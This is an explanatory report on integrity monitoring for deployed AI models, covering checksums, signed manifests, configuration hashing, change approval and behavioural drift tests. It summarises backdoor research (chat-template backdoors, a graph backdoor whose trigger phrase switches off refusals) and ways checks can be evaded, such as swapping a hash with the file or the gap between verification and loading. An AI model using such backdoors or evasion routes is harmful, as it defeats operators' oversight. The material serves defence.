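# Integrity monitoring for deployed AI models: detecting tampering, unauthorised change and manipulation

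## What is monitored in a deployed AI system, and against what

Integrity monitoring is the continuous check that a deployed AI model, its settings and the software around it are still the ones its operator approved, and that the model still behaves as it did at approval. As elsewhere in computer security, "integrity" means that nobody has changed the system except through an approved process. The practice borrows from software administration, where administrators have long compared files with a recorded good copy, and from machine-learning engineering, where engineers watch models for a decline in accuracy. Language models make both jobs harder because the same model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it.

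*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the monitoring of AI systems after release into six categories. Integrity monitoring draws on three of them: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure) and security (whether the system is safe from attack and misuse).

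### From a question to an answer

Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. A customer asks, "Can I use my card in Japan?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, with a 2% fee." Eleven parts of the system helped determine that answer.

The question first reaches a router, a program that selects which model, and which copy of it, will answer. Some routers send easy questions to a cheaper model. A buyer who goes through a third-party gateway depends completely on the router. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines gateways that might answer a share of requests with a different model, or with a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the reference copy's 16. This coarser rounding, called quantisation, saves memory and money but can change the answers.

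The bank's software then assembles the model's input text. The system prompt comes first. It is a set of instructions that the bank wrote once and the customer never sees, such as to keep to banking matters and give no tax advice. Next are passages from a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents, in this case the bank's help pages. The 2% probably came from one of these pages. Anyone who edits that page can change the answer without changing the model.

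At this point the text is still a list of messages with roles attached, but a language model takes one long sequence as input, with no built-in roles. The chat template is a small program, run on every request, that joins the messages into a single text with markers showing where the instructions end and the customer's words begin. It can contain conditions and loops like any other program, but *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) observes that users generally take it for mere formatting.

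The tokenizer cuts the resulting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed table. It uses the same table to turn the model's output back into text. If somebody swapped two entries in that table, the model would perform the same calculations as before, but on the wrong numbers.

Those numbers go into the model itself. The weights are the values that training produced, billions of them in a large model. The computational graph is the order of operations that combines the weights with the incoming numbers, so changing the graph changes the model even if the weights stay the same. The bank may also have loaded an adapter, a small extra set of weights trained on its own conversations, to make the replies sound more like the bank's.

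One pass through the graph yields a score for every token in the table, and the sampling parameters govern how the software turns those scores into a choice. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

*p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)*

where *T* is the temperature, the best known of these parameters. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At *T* = 1 the first comes up 73% of the time, at *T* = 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at *T* = 2 only 62%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top token. The chosen token joins the text and the pass repeats until the answer is complete, so one number in a settings file affects every word the customer reads.

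All of this runs on inference software and hardware. The software loads the files, runs the graph and groups many users' requests into batches. The hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs), does the arithmetic with a limited number of digits, so it rounds the results. A 2025 conference paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can all change a model's responses significantly. In reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, a small early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

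The system's artefacts are the files among these parts, namely the weights, tokenizer, chat template and adapter. Its configuration consists of the system prompt, sampling parameters, routing rules and the list of tools the model may use. The way artefacts are packaged varies. GGUF, a common format for quantised models, puts the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

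### Four causes of a changed answer

Suppose the bank's assistant starts telling customers that their cards do not work in Japan. The cause could be an approved update that had an unexpected effect. It could be an accident, such as a bug or an old file copied to one of forty servers. It could be tampering, which is a deliberate unauthorised change to the model, its settings or the software that runs it. Or it could be manipulation, where somebody deliberately influences the model through the inputs, feedback or data it receives, without editing its files or settings.

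From the outside, approved changes and accidental ones can be very hard to tell apart. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Two were approved updates. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the program look frozen, and on 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The prompt line had been through weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The other change was accidental. A release of 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful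 and repetitive. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test all missed the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find the root cause.

Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API (the interface through which other programs reach the model) and its inference layer were unaffected. Early on, it had more trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Comparing the system with the approved version would not have helped much, because the faulty code also went out in an official release. Accidents can also happen at lower levels of the system, as Anthropic's serving faults did in 2025.

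Who could cause a change depends mostly on access. An insider with permission to edit the system prompt can improve it, damage it by mistake or sabotage it, and the edit can look much the same in each case. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in 2025. An intruder has to gain access first, which may leave traces in the login records before the system gives any unusual answers.

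A supplier can alter what the bank receives before any of the bank's own checks begin. Suppliers include community members as well as model developers. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, and Fogel and colleagues note that users rely heavily on community members for the quantised files they actually run. Where a firm rents a model, the supplier can change it at any time. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Gao and colleagues that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, because their output differed from the reference. A cheaper quantised copy, a careless setting or a deliberate swap could each explain the difference, so the result does not establish a motive. A supplier may also approve an update without the bank knowing about it.

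Ordinary users have no access to the files, so they can only attack the system through manipulation. They can craft misleading questions, or mark correct answers as wrong if the bank retrains on feedback. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses the term data poisoning for malicious data introduced into a training set. A change to the retrieval index can be tampering or manipulation, depending on how it is made. It is tampering if an intruder rewrites a stored help page, but manipulation if a stranger posts a false claim on a public forum and the index then gathers it through its normal approved process.

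### Baselines, checksums and alarms

To notice any of this, the bank needs a baseline, a record of an approved state or behaviour to compare with later measurements. For a file, the baseline can be a checksum (also called a hash or digest), which is a short value computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character checksum whatever the size of the file, and changing a single bit of a 50-gigabyte weights file gives a completely different checksum. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash, so finding another file with the same checksum is infeasible. A manifest is a list of a model's files with the checksum of each.

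An intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the manifest as well. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends keeping the hash values in a secure vault. A signature adds evidence of who approved the manifest. The approver computes the signature from the manifest with a private key. Unless someone has stolen that key, anyone with the matching public key can verify that the approver signed this exact manifest.

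The baseline for a model's behaviour is a set of statistics, because behaviour has no checksum to compare. These might include the share of test questions the model gets right, the average length of a reply or the rate at which it refuses. Performance drift is a change over time in how well or in what way a deployed model performs, whatever the cause. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as a rush of travel questions every August. NSA advises operators to watch for data drift because it could be a sign of compromise, though an ordinary seasonal change seems the likelier explanation most of the time. There is no settled answer to how far a statistic may move before somebody should act. Participants in NIST's workshops called for "deviation thresholds", and Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in the field.

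Any such threshold will sometimes produce a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of checks that raise an alarm although nothing has changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that uses only the returned text to check whether a provider serves the model it names, and its false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at or below 0.069. That is a good result, since honest providers configure the same model differently. *AgentProv* reports that text-based tests can falsely accuse honest providers because they add their own system prompts. Still, an operator who ran a check with a rate of 0.069 every day would face about 25 false alarms a year, and hourly checks would produce about 600. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. The *API-TAIL* test already misses some. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting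 it in 13 of 16 settings, and a lower chance in the other three.

Other evidence can help to confirm or dismiss an alarm. A slightly odd batch of answers means little by itself, but it is more suspicious if it came ten minutes after an unscheduled login to the server that stores the adapter. Someone needs both records in one place to see the connection. A security information and event management system (SIEM) is software that gathers logs from many sources, correlates them and raises alerts. Rao and colleagues report that gathering logs is difficult in practice because those of a large service are scattered across its infrastructure.

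### "Is it the same thing?" and "Does it act the same?"

Identity checks compare files, settings or loaded software with the approved version. They include checksums, signatures, configuration comparison, checks on the model in memory, and attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software and data a machine has loaded. Behaviour checks look for changes in how the system acts. The operator repeatedly sends it fixed test inputs and compares the answers with the baseline, and also tracks drift statistics on live traffic.

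A system can respond differently to the same prompt even when nothing in it has changed and a checksum of its weights would be the same in every run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which would be expected to produce identical answers, and getting 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The article attributes the differences to server load, which affects how many requests are processed in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order affects the sum. After the engineers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers matched.

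A matching checksum also does not show that the approved file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about quantised models in public registries that do not work, and such a file can still pass a checksum test if it is exactly what its publisher uploaded.

Conversely, a changed system can act the same as before, at least on the questions someone thinks to ask. Fogel and colleagues altered only the chat templates of eighteen models. Each system then held a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, yet ordinary answers showed no measurable decline. A bank that tested such a model with everyday questions would have approved it. Comparing the file with the original publisher's checksum would have exposed the change, but a checksum copied from the page that offered the altered file would have matched.

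Official guidance asks for both sorts of check. Under the UK code, developers are to release cryptographic hashes for model components and should keep a log of changes to system prompts. Operators should analyse their logs and watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a European standard adopted in December 2025, also includes a principle on monitoring system behaviour.

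### Places of change and the checks that could notice them

| Place of change | Example | Identity check | Behaviour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A 4-bit copy replaces the approved file | Checksum and signature; check of the model in memory | Fixed test inputs |
| Tokenizer | Two table entries swapped | Checksum and signature | Fixed test inputs |
| Chat template | An added instruction | Checksum and signature | Fixed test inputs, if one of them sets off the instruction |
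| Adapter | The wrong adapter loaded | Checksum; comparison of the list of loaded adapters | Fixed test inputs |
| Computational graph | An added operation | Checksum of the file or code that defines it; check of the running model | Fixed test inputs |
| System prompt | A new line | Configuration comparison; tamper-evident log of edits | Fixed test inputs; drift statistics |
| Sampling parameters | A higher temperature | Configuration comparison | Drift statistics on length and variety of answers |
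| Retrieval index | A false help page | Checksum of stored documents; log of additions | Fixed test inputs on known facts |
| Inference software | A release with a bug | Signature on the software; attestation | Fixed test inputs; drift statistics |
| Hardware | A different GPU version | Attestation; inventory comparison | Repeated fixed test inputs |
| Router | A tenth of requests sent to another model | Comparison of routing rules | Many repeated test inputs; drift statistics per server |
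| User inputs and feedback | A campaign of false ratings | None, since no file or setting differs beforehand | Drift statistics on inputs, ratings and answers |

A firm that rents its model through an API can use little of the identity column. It holds its own system prompt and retrieval index and usually sets some sampling parameters, but the supplier holds the rest, and the firm cannot compute checksums for files it never receives. The NSA guidance does not cover such firms. The UK code encourages developers to offer versioned APIs, which give the customer a version name to record in its baseline. The customer must still trust the supplier that the name matches the model, or test the model's answers.

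## Checking model files with checksums and signatures

An operator that runs its own copy of a model can compare each file bit for bit with the approved version. The procedure is to hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest, sign the manifest and keep the signature apart from the model. The operator then verifies the files when they arrive, when the model goes into service and each time a server loads it. If anything differs, the server does not load the model. Scheduled checks detect changes made between these verifications. Distributors of ordinary software have long done much of this. Models are harder to check this way, mainly because they are so large and because people often convert them from one form to another.

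### Hashing the files and listing them

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on a model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the files take up 140 GB, and a server that hashes 2 GB a second needs 70 seconds to check them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a Llama 3.1 model of similar size, 131.43 GB, in the company's public catalogue.

Changing even one byte among the 140 billion changes the file's checksum. The same happens with a short input. The SHA-256 checksum of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", whose first letter differs by a single bit, starts with 185f8db3. Comparing the two checksums doesn't reveal how large the change was or where it happened.

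*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends one hash per file for all but small models, and hashes of portions of files for the very largest models. Separate hashes let a server hash several files at once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB, so the bank's model would probably arrive as seven files. A server hashing all seven at once, each at 2 GB a second, would finish in 10 seconds.

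Before signing the manifest, the software puts it in a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout. Otherwise two manifests with the same entries in a different order would have different checksums, and a signature on one would not be valid for the other.

The publisher could sign every file separately instead, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix and match signed files. Last year's tokenizer and this year's weights might each have a valid signature and still produce nonsense together. A signed manifest prevents this because its signature covers the whole set of files.

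### Why a bare checksum is not enough

A checksum stored next to the file protects well against accidents. If a download breaks off or a disk corrupts a block, the file no longer matches its checksum. But an intruder who can overwrite the weights can normally also replace a checksum in the same folder, and the bank's check would then pass. Computing the new checksum takes 70 seconds and no special skill.

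Storing checksums in a vault, as NSA recommends, keeps them out of an intruder's reach. NSA also advises operators to archive an encrypted copy of each release and to store the keys and hashes separately from the encrypted model. This works well within one organisation, but it is less helpful to people outside it who download a public model, because they also need a trustworthy way to get the checksum.

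A signature solves most of this problem. Without the private key, an intruder cannot produce a valid signature for an altered manifest, so the signature file can safely be stored beside the model. The bank must still protect its record of whose signature it expects, since an intruder who could change that record could sign with a different key. It should also record which version it approved, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature and an intruder could put it back.

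### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes the signature as detached, meaning that it is a separate file, and as covering weights, configuration files and tokenizers as one unit. Because the signature is separate, nobody has to repackage the model to add it.

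The signature file has three layers. The inner layer is the manifest, a list of files and their checksums written as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software. The middle layer is a signed envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what other people need to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

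A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key or a company certificate, but the tool defaults to Sigstore, a set of public signing services, so developers don't have to protect a key for years. An engineer first logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, while an automated training program can use its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. After the tool signs the manifest, Sigstore records the event in a public transparency log, which anyone can read and nobody can alter undetected. The bundle includes the time of the log entry and proof that the entry exists, so users can still verify the signature long after the certificate expires.

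If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but someone at the company still has to watch the log for unauthorised entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* slightly overstates this protection when it says that the log prevents such releases.

To verify a model, the user names the expected signer and the login service that confirms the signer's identity. Naming the signer matters because anyone with a suitable account can make a valid Sigstore signature. The tool checks the signature and identity, then recomputes the checksums from the files on disk, which must all match the manifest. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, verified it and then deleted one file, config.json. The next verification failed, although the weights had not changed.

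Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. A buyer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks them with the OMS tool. Buyers who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from NGC's servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers might be able to replace all three files. A cautious buyer would confirm the certificate once through another channel and keep a copy. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the verification tool, since a fake tool could approve a tampered model.

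NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, so it recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at publication.

Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, began using OMS as an experiment. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, with the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Authors upload as before, and users see a "signed" status. This makes it harder for a stranger to pass off a model as Meta's. But in this design Kaggle both confirms the account's identity and makes the signature, so someone who took over Kaggle could presumably sign in any user's name. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates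 the risk of a malicious distributor, but that seems right only if producers sign models before uploading them and users verify the signatures themselves.

### When to verify, and what to do about a mismatch

A check at download can't detect later changes to the files, and a model may sit on a company's servers for months. Maruseac and colleagues recommend verifying the model each time somebody uses it, including when a hub receives it, a company selects it for deployment or a developer builds another model from it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying it right after download and ideally again just before loading it from disk into memory.

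Frequent checks take time. If the bank starts an extra server to cope with a rush of customers, a 70-second check could make those customers wait another 70 seconds. Parallel hashing can shorten the delay, as can hashing the data while the server loads it into memory, because the server then reads it from disk only once.

Unlike a behaviour test, a checksum produces practically no statistical false alarms, because a different value means that at least one byte differs. The change may still be harmless, such as a corrected typo in a README file. Files that do not belong to the model can also cause problems. Before signing, Red Hat removed the hidden folder where Git, a version control program, keeps its records, so that the signature would not cover it. It is better to decide which files to cover when writing the manifest than to let staff get used to ignoring failures.

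The safest response to a mismatch is for the server to refuse to load the model, keep the suspect files for later examination and load the last approved copy instead. The NSA advises operators to prepare automated rollbacks for such cases. The approved copy also has to pass verification, because an intruder could have tampered with it too.

Software should treat a missing signature the same way as a bad one. If it gives a warning and loads the model anyway, an intruder can bypass the check by deleting the signature file. Files not listed in the manifest are also suspicious, because the inference software might load one of them. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could reject uploads with unlisted components, and an operator can apply the same rule to its own servers.

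Scheduled checks are useful because a server can run for weeks without reloading its model. An intruder could alter the files on disk during that time and wait for the next restart. The check at loading would catch this, but a scheduled check could catch it weeks earlier, while the login records are still recent. The NSA recommends continuous scans of models and their hosting environments for tampering, but doesn't give an interval. At 70 seconds each, hourly checks would take about 2% of a server's time. They would cover only the files on disk, so changes made in memory after loading need a different kind of check.

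### Which files the manifest must cover

Hashing only a model's weights, which make up nearly all of its bytes, can miss tampering elsewhere in the file. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, by altering the computational graph and leaving the trained weights unchanged. The models were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, which stores the graph as well as the weights. With the backdoor in place, a secret phrase at the start of a prompt would switch off the model's refusals.

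In tests on a standard set of harmful requests, the attack never succeeded on the original models, but it succeeded on 62% of requests with the altered Phi-3 and 70% with the altered Llama. Answers to ordinary requests looked the same as before. Each response took about 1.2% longer, or roughly 5 milliseconds on top of 400, which an operator could easily attribute to a busy server.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that traditional model checksums are ineffective against this attack, which is true of checksums that cover only the weights. But the graph is also stored in a file, so a manifest with a checksum for every file in the approved release would expose the change. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file from the graph, so it is easy to hash one and forget the other.

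As defences, they advise developers to hash or sign the full graph, and they propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases. They also suggest that companies compare the graph of each redeployed model with a stored baseline. This comparison takes longer to interpret than a checksum, but it shows reviewers which operations were added.

The same reasoning applies to the tokenizer, the adapter and the chat template, where Fogel and colleagues hid their backdoors, and to anything the system fetches after it starts. Red Hat notes that many systems load components dynamically, for example by swapping layers or using an external vocabulary. A manifest of the original folder does not cover those components unless the operator adds them.

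Some files are risky even with a valid signature. Files in pickle, a Python format that some developers use for weights, can run arbitrary code when a program opens them. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a deployment rule that a company might enforce alongside the signature check.

### Quantised and converted models

If the bank finds its 140 GB model too expensive to run, it might quantise the weights to 4 bits. The new files come to about 35 GB, and their checksums have no relation to the old ones. Converting the files to another format also changes the checksums, even if every weight keeps its exact value. The publisher's signature remains valid only for the original files, which the bank no longer runs.

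The Coalition for Secure AI holds that whoever derives a new model by fine-tuning, quantisation or any other change to the earlier artefact must sign it. In the bank's case, an engineer would verify the original, convert it on a controlled machine, test the result, hash the new files and sign a new manifest. The engineer should also record the original's checksum and the conversion tool's version and settings.

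The Coalition calls such a record a provenance claim, in which a named party states that a model came from particular inputs through a particular process. An auditor can use it to trace the bank's files back to the publisher's. If the tool produces identical output every time, the auditor can also repeat the conversion and compare checksums. In September 2025, signed provenance was still planned for future releases of OMS. Until OMS supports it, the operator has to keep and sign this record separately.

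The test before signing is important because conversions do go wrong. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Louloudakis and Rajan tested an ONNX graph optimiser on over 500 models. About 9.2% of the optimisations crashed or produced invalid models, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. A signature on one of those outputs would identify who made it but would not reveal the damage.

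The bank often cannot trace a community member's quantised file back to the developer's original. It may be able to verify who uploaded the file, but it has to take that person's word for how it was made. If the original is available, converting it in-house is safer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a careful check leaves a gap between verification and use. In a simple setup, one program hashes the files and the inference software then reads them again. If an intruder swaps a file between the two readings, the server loads an altered model even though the check succeeded. The operator can make the files read-only before the check, which helps unless the intruder has administrator rights. Hashing the data once it is in memory narrows the gap further, and Red Hat reports that the OMS library can do this.

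Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived certificates for this reason and cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of a leaked key. The better-known part of that attack, which came to light in 2020, is arguably more worrying because it didn't require a leaked key. Intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual.

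Short-lived certificates make old keys useless to a thief, but they do not prevent an attack like SolarWinds, because an intruder inside the training system or an authorised engineer's account can request a new certificate. Google recommends signing models during training and verifying them before every use, but says this protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

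Signing a model does not fix problems it already has, such as the effects of poor training or a backdoor in the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that producers sign claims about those properties, such as a score on a named test. The score could still be false, but the producer could not later deny having claimed it, and buyers could stop trusting that producer.

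### Official guidance

Governments endorse file verification but leave most of the details to operators. The most specific guidance on models came from the NSA and its partners in 2024. They ask operators to confirm the origin and integrity of each artefact with cryptographic methods, digital signatures and checksums. Operators should also keep code, models and configurations under version control, and inspect imported models in a secure development zone before using them elsewhere. In one example, the agencies suggest encrypting weights files to protect their integrity, but ordinary encryption only keeps the contents secret. To reveal changes, the encryption must also authenticate the data.

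In May 2025, NSA and most of the same partners published *AI Data Security*, which applies checksums and signatures to datasets. The agencies say that whoever revises a training set should sign the revision, preferably with a method that could withstand a future quantum computer. For models trained by another party, they ask for assurances that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. They do not ask for a signature on the model itself, so the 2024 advice is still the relevant guidance for model files.

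The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components so that recipients can verify their authenticity. The UK code also asks for hashes, but the ETSI standard is firmer because it uses "shall", which marks a requirement under ETSI's drafting rules. A hash can verify authenticity only if it reaches recipients by a route that an intruder does not control. ETSI does not require a signature. Operators must have tools to track and authenticate their assets and should be able to restore a known good state, but the standard does not require them to verify a model each time they load it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard.

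NIST's guidance is unfinished. The agency maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and is writing "overlays" that adapt selected controls to AI. NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which is used for tasks such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The proposed controls cover software and information integrity, automated response to integrity violations, provenance and component authenticity. Together they could support most of the procedure, including the refusal to load. So far, NIST has only listed these controls, without explaining how to apply them to model files. The overlay for generative AI is due later in the series.

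NIST intended to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with an executive order, and the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST plans to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

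## Detecting unauthorised changes to prompts and settings

A signed manifest covers the files that make up the model, but an operator can change the system prompt, sampling parameters, routing rules or tool permissions without touching those files. These settings need their own baseline, an approved copy to compare with the live configuration. The comparison is quick and needs few resources. It is harder to verify that someone approved each change and that the approved text does what its author intended.

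### Why settings are easier to change than weights

The bank's system prompt is easier to alter than the model's weights. Altering weights to produce a particular behaviour takes some skill, and replacing them means moving 140 GB of data. The prompt might be 400 words long, or about 2,500 bytes, and editing it takes no more skill than writing a sentence. If the software reads the prompt afresh for every request, an edit affects the next customer without a restart or a new release.

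Staff also edit prompts as part of their ordinary work, so an unauthorised edit doesn't stand out. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompt changes in software repositories, found that developers mostly changed prompts while adding features, and less often while fixing bugs or tidying code. A reviewer checking a new feature's code could easily miss a sentence of English within it.

Some firms keep their prompts in an ordinary database, which lets staff edit them without releasing new software but also lets anyone who can write to the database change how the assistant behaves. One such case came to light in March 2026, after CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, pointed its software at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the software found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets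 an outsider's text run as a database command, at an address that required no login. Within two hours it could read and write the whole production database, including Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, but does not say that anyone did.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability, which the firm fixed within hours. It also says an investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data, but it doesn't mention prompts. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the post before publication, which makes the claim about prompts more credible. Still, CodeWall did not publish its exact queries, so outsiders cannot confirm every step, as D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security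 Failure*. He treats the case as an ordinary software flaw that reached an AI system, and advises firms to look for prompts, routing rules and retrieval policies stored as editable database rows.

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. This is not always true, because a database can log every write if its operator enables that setting. But the log is useful only if somebody compares it with a list of expected changes.

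### Comparing the live configuration with the approved one

The bank can keep its approved configuration under version control, which records every past version of a file and who made each change. Each time staff approve a version, a program converts it to a canonical form and computes its hash. Every server does the same with the settings it has loaded, and a separate monitoring service compares each server's hash with the approved one.

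As with a manifest, the canonical form makes equal settings give equal hashes. The program sorts the names and writes every number in one way, so that 0.7 and 0.70 count as the same temperature. It must leave the system prompt exactly as written, because an extra space or line break reaches the model and can change the tokens. It must also keep the tools in their original order if the software copies the list into the model's input.

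The program should also write out every default value. Suppose the bank never sets a temperature, and an update to the inference software lowers the default from 1 to 0.7. The answers become less varied, but the bank's settings file has not changed, so its hash still matches. A changed default can affect most users. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, most users stayed on the new default despite notices reminding them that they could change it.

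Operators should hash what each server has loaded, as well as the file or database row it came from, because a server may still hold last week's prompt in memory, or somebody may have altered its copy directly. Hashing 2,500 bytes takes about a millionth of a second at the speed assumed earlier for model files, so a server can do it for every request and write the result in the request's log entry. A service that only polls the servers once a minute could miss an edit made and reversed between polls.

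During an approved update, some of the bank's forty servers will have the new version while others have the old one. The monitoring service can accept both hashes for, say, fifteen minutes. After that, it should raise an alarm for the old hash too, because old prompts, like old model releases, can have known flaws. A fully compromised server could report the approved hash while using a different prompt, and detecting that requires checks on the running machine.

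### Tying each change to an approval

A different hash shows only that something changed. To find out whether the change was authorised, the monitoring service looks for a change ticket, which records who asked for the change, who approved it and when it may take effect. The ticket should contain the hash of the text that the approver read. Otherwise an employee could get approval for a harmless edit and then add another line before release.

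Two-person approval means that nobody can release a change alone. Version control software can enforce this by rejecting any edit that lacks approval from someone other than its author, and by cancelling the approval if the author changes the text afterwards. Administrators can often switch such rules off, so doing that should also require a second person, or at least raise an alarm. In an emergency, one engineer could be allowed to restore the previous approved version, but not to write a new one. Two-person approval would still fail if both people colluded, or if the second approved everything without reading it.

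Suppose an employee adds one sentence to the bank's system prompt: "Recommend the Gold card to anyone who mentions travel." A customer who asks about using their card in Japan now hears that it works there with a 2% fee, and that the Gold card has no fee. The answer looks helpful, and few customers would complain. The bank's checks will show different things depending on how the employee added the sentence.

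| Check | Written directly into the live database | Released through version control without a second approver | Approved and released normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums of the model files | Match | Match | Match |
| Hash of the loaded prompt against the current release | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| Line-by-line comparison with the current release | Shows the added sentence | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
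| Search for a valid ticket | Finds none | Finds no second approval | Finds one |
| Fixed test question about cards abroad | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |

The hash comparison detects only the direct edit. The ticket search also detects the release that skipped approval, as long as the employee can't alter the tickets. If the bank approved the sentence and later regrets it, none of the identity checks will raise an alarm. The model's answer to the test question changes in all three cases, but the test detects this only because somebody included a question about travel.

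### Prompts assembled at run time

The example so far uses one fixed prompt, but many systems fill in a template for every request, adding the date, the customer's account details and passages from the retrieval index. The complete text is different nearly every time, so there is no single approved hash to compare it with.

Templates can also include or leave out whole passages. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), an article on a Chinese developer site, reproduces a template that xAI published for its chatbot Grok. A line about searching the web appears unless a switch disables search, and a passage about remembering past conversations appears only if another switch enables memory. Two independent switches allow four versions of the prompt, and ten would allow 1,024. Approving each version soon becomes impractical, so the operator can instead hash the template and the code that fills it,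 and keep an approved list of values for each switch.

Checking the parts of a prompt separately can miss errors in how they fit together. A useful extra test is to fill in the prompt template with an invented customer, a fixed date and a fixed help page, then hash the complete text. If this hash changes in a release that was supposed to change only the program code, someone should read the new text before it goes live. The operator would have to repeat the test for the most common combinations of switches.

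The bank can hash each help page when it approves the page, and check the hash whenever the software retrieves the page. The customer's question, the account details and live web results have no approved version to check against, so the bank can only log them. For each request, the log could hold the template's hash, the switch values, the names and hashes of the retrieved pages, and the remaining text, so that investigators could reconstruct what the model received. Where privacy rules forbid storing the text, the bank could keep a hash of it made with a secret key. It could then test whether a particular text was the one used, but it couldn't recover a text it no longer had.

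Text from the web can alter a model's answers even if hashes show that its prompt and settings are unchanged. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme. A log of the search results would have revealed the cause, which a comparison of settings would have missed.

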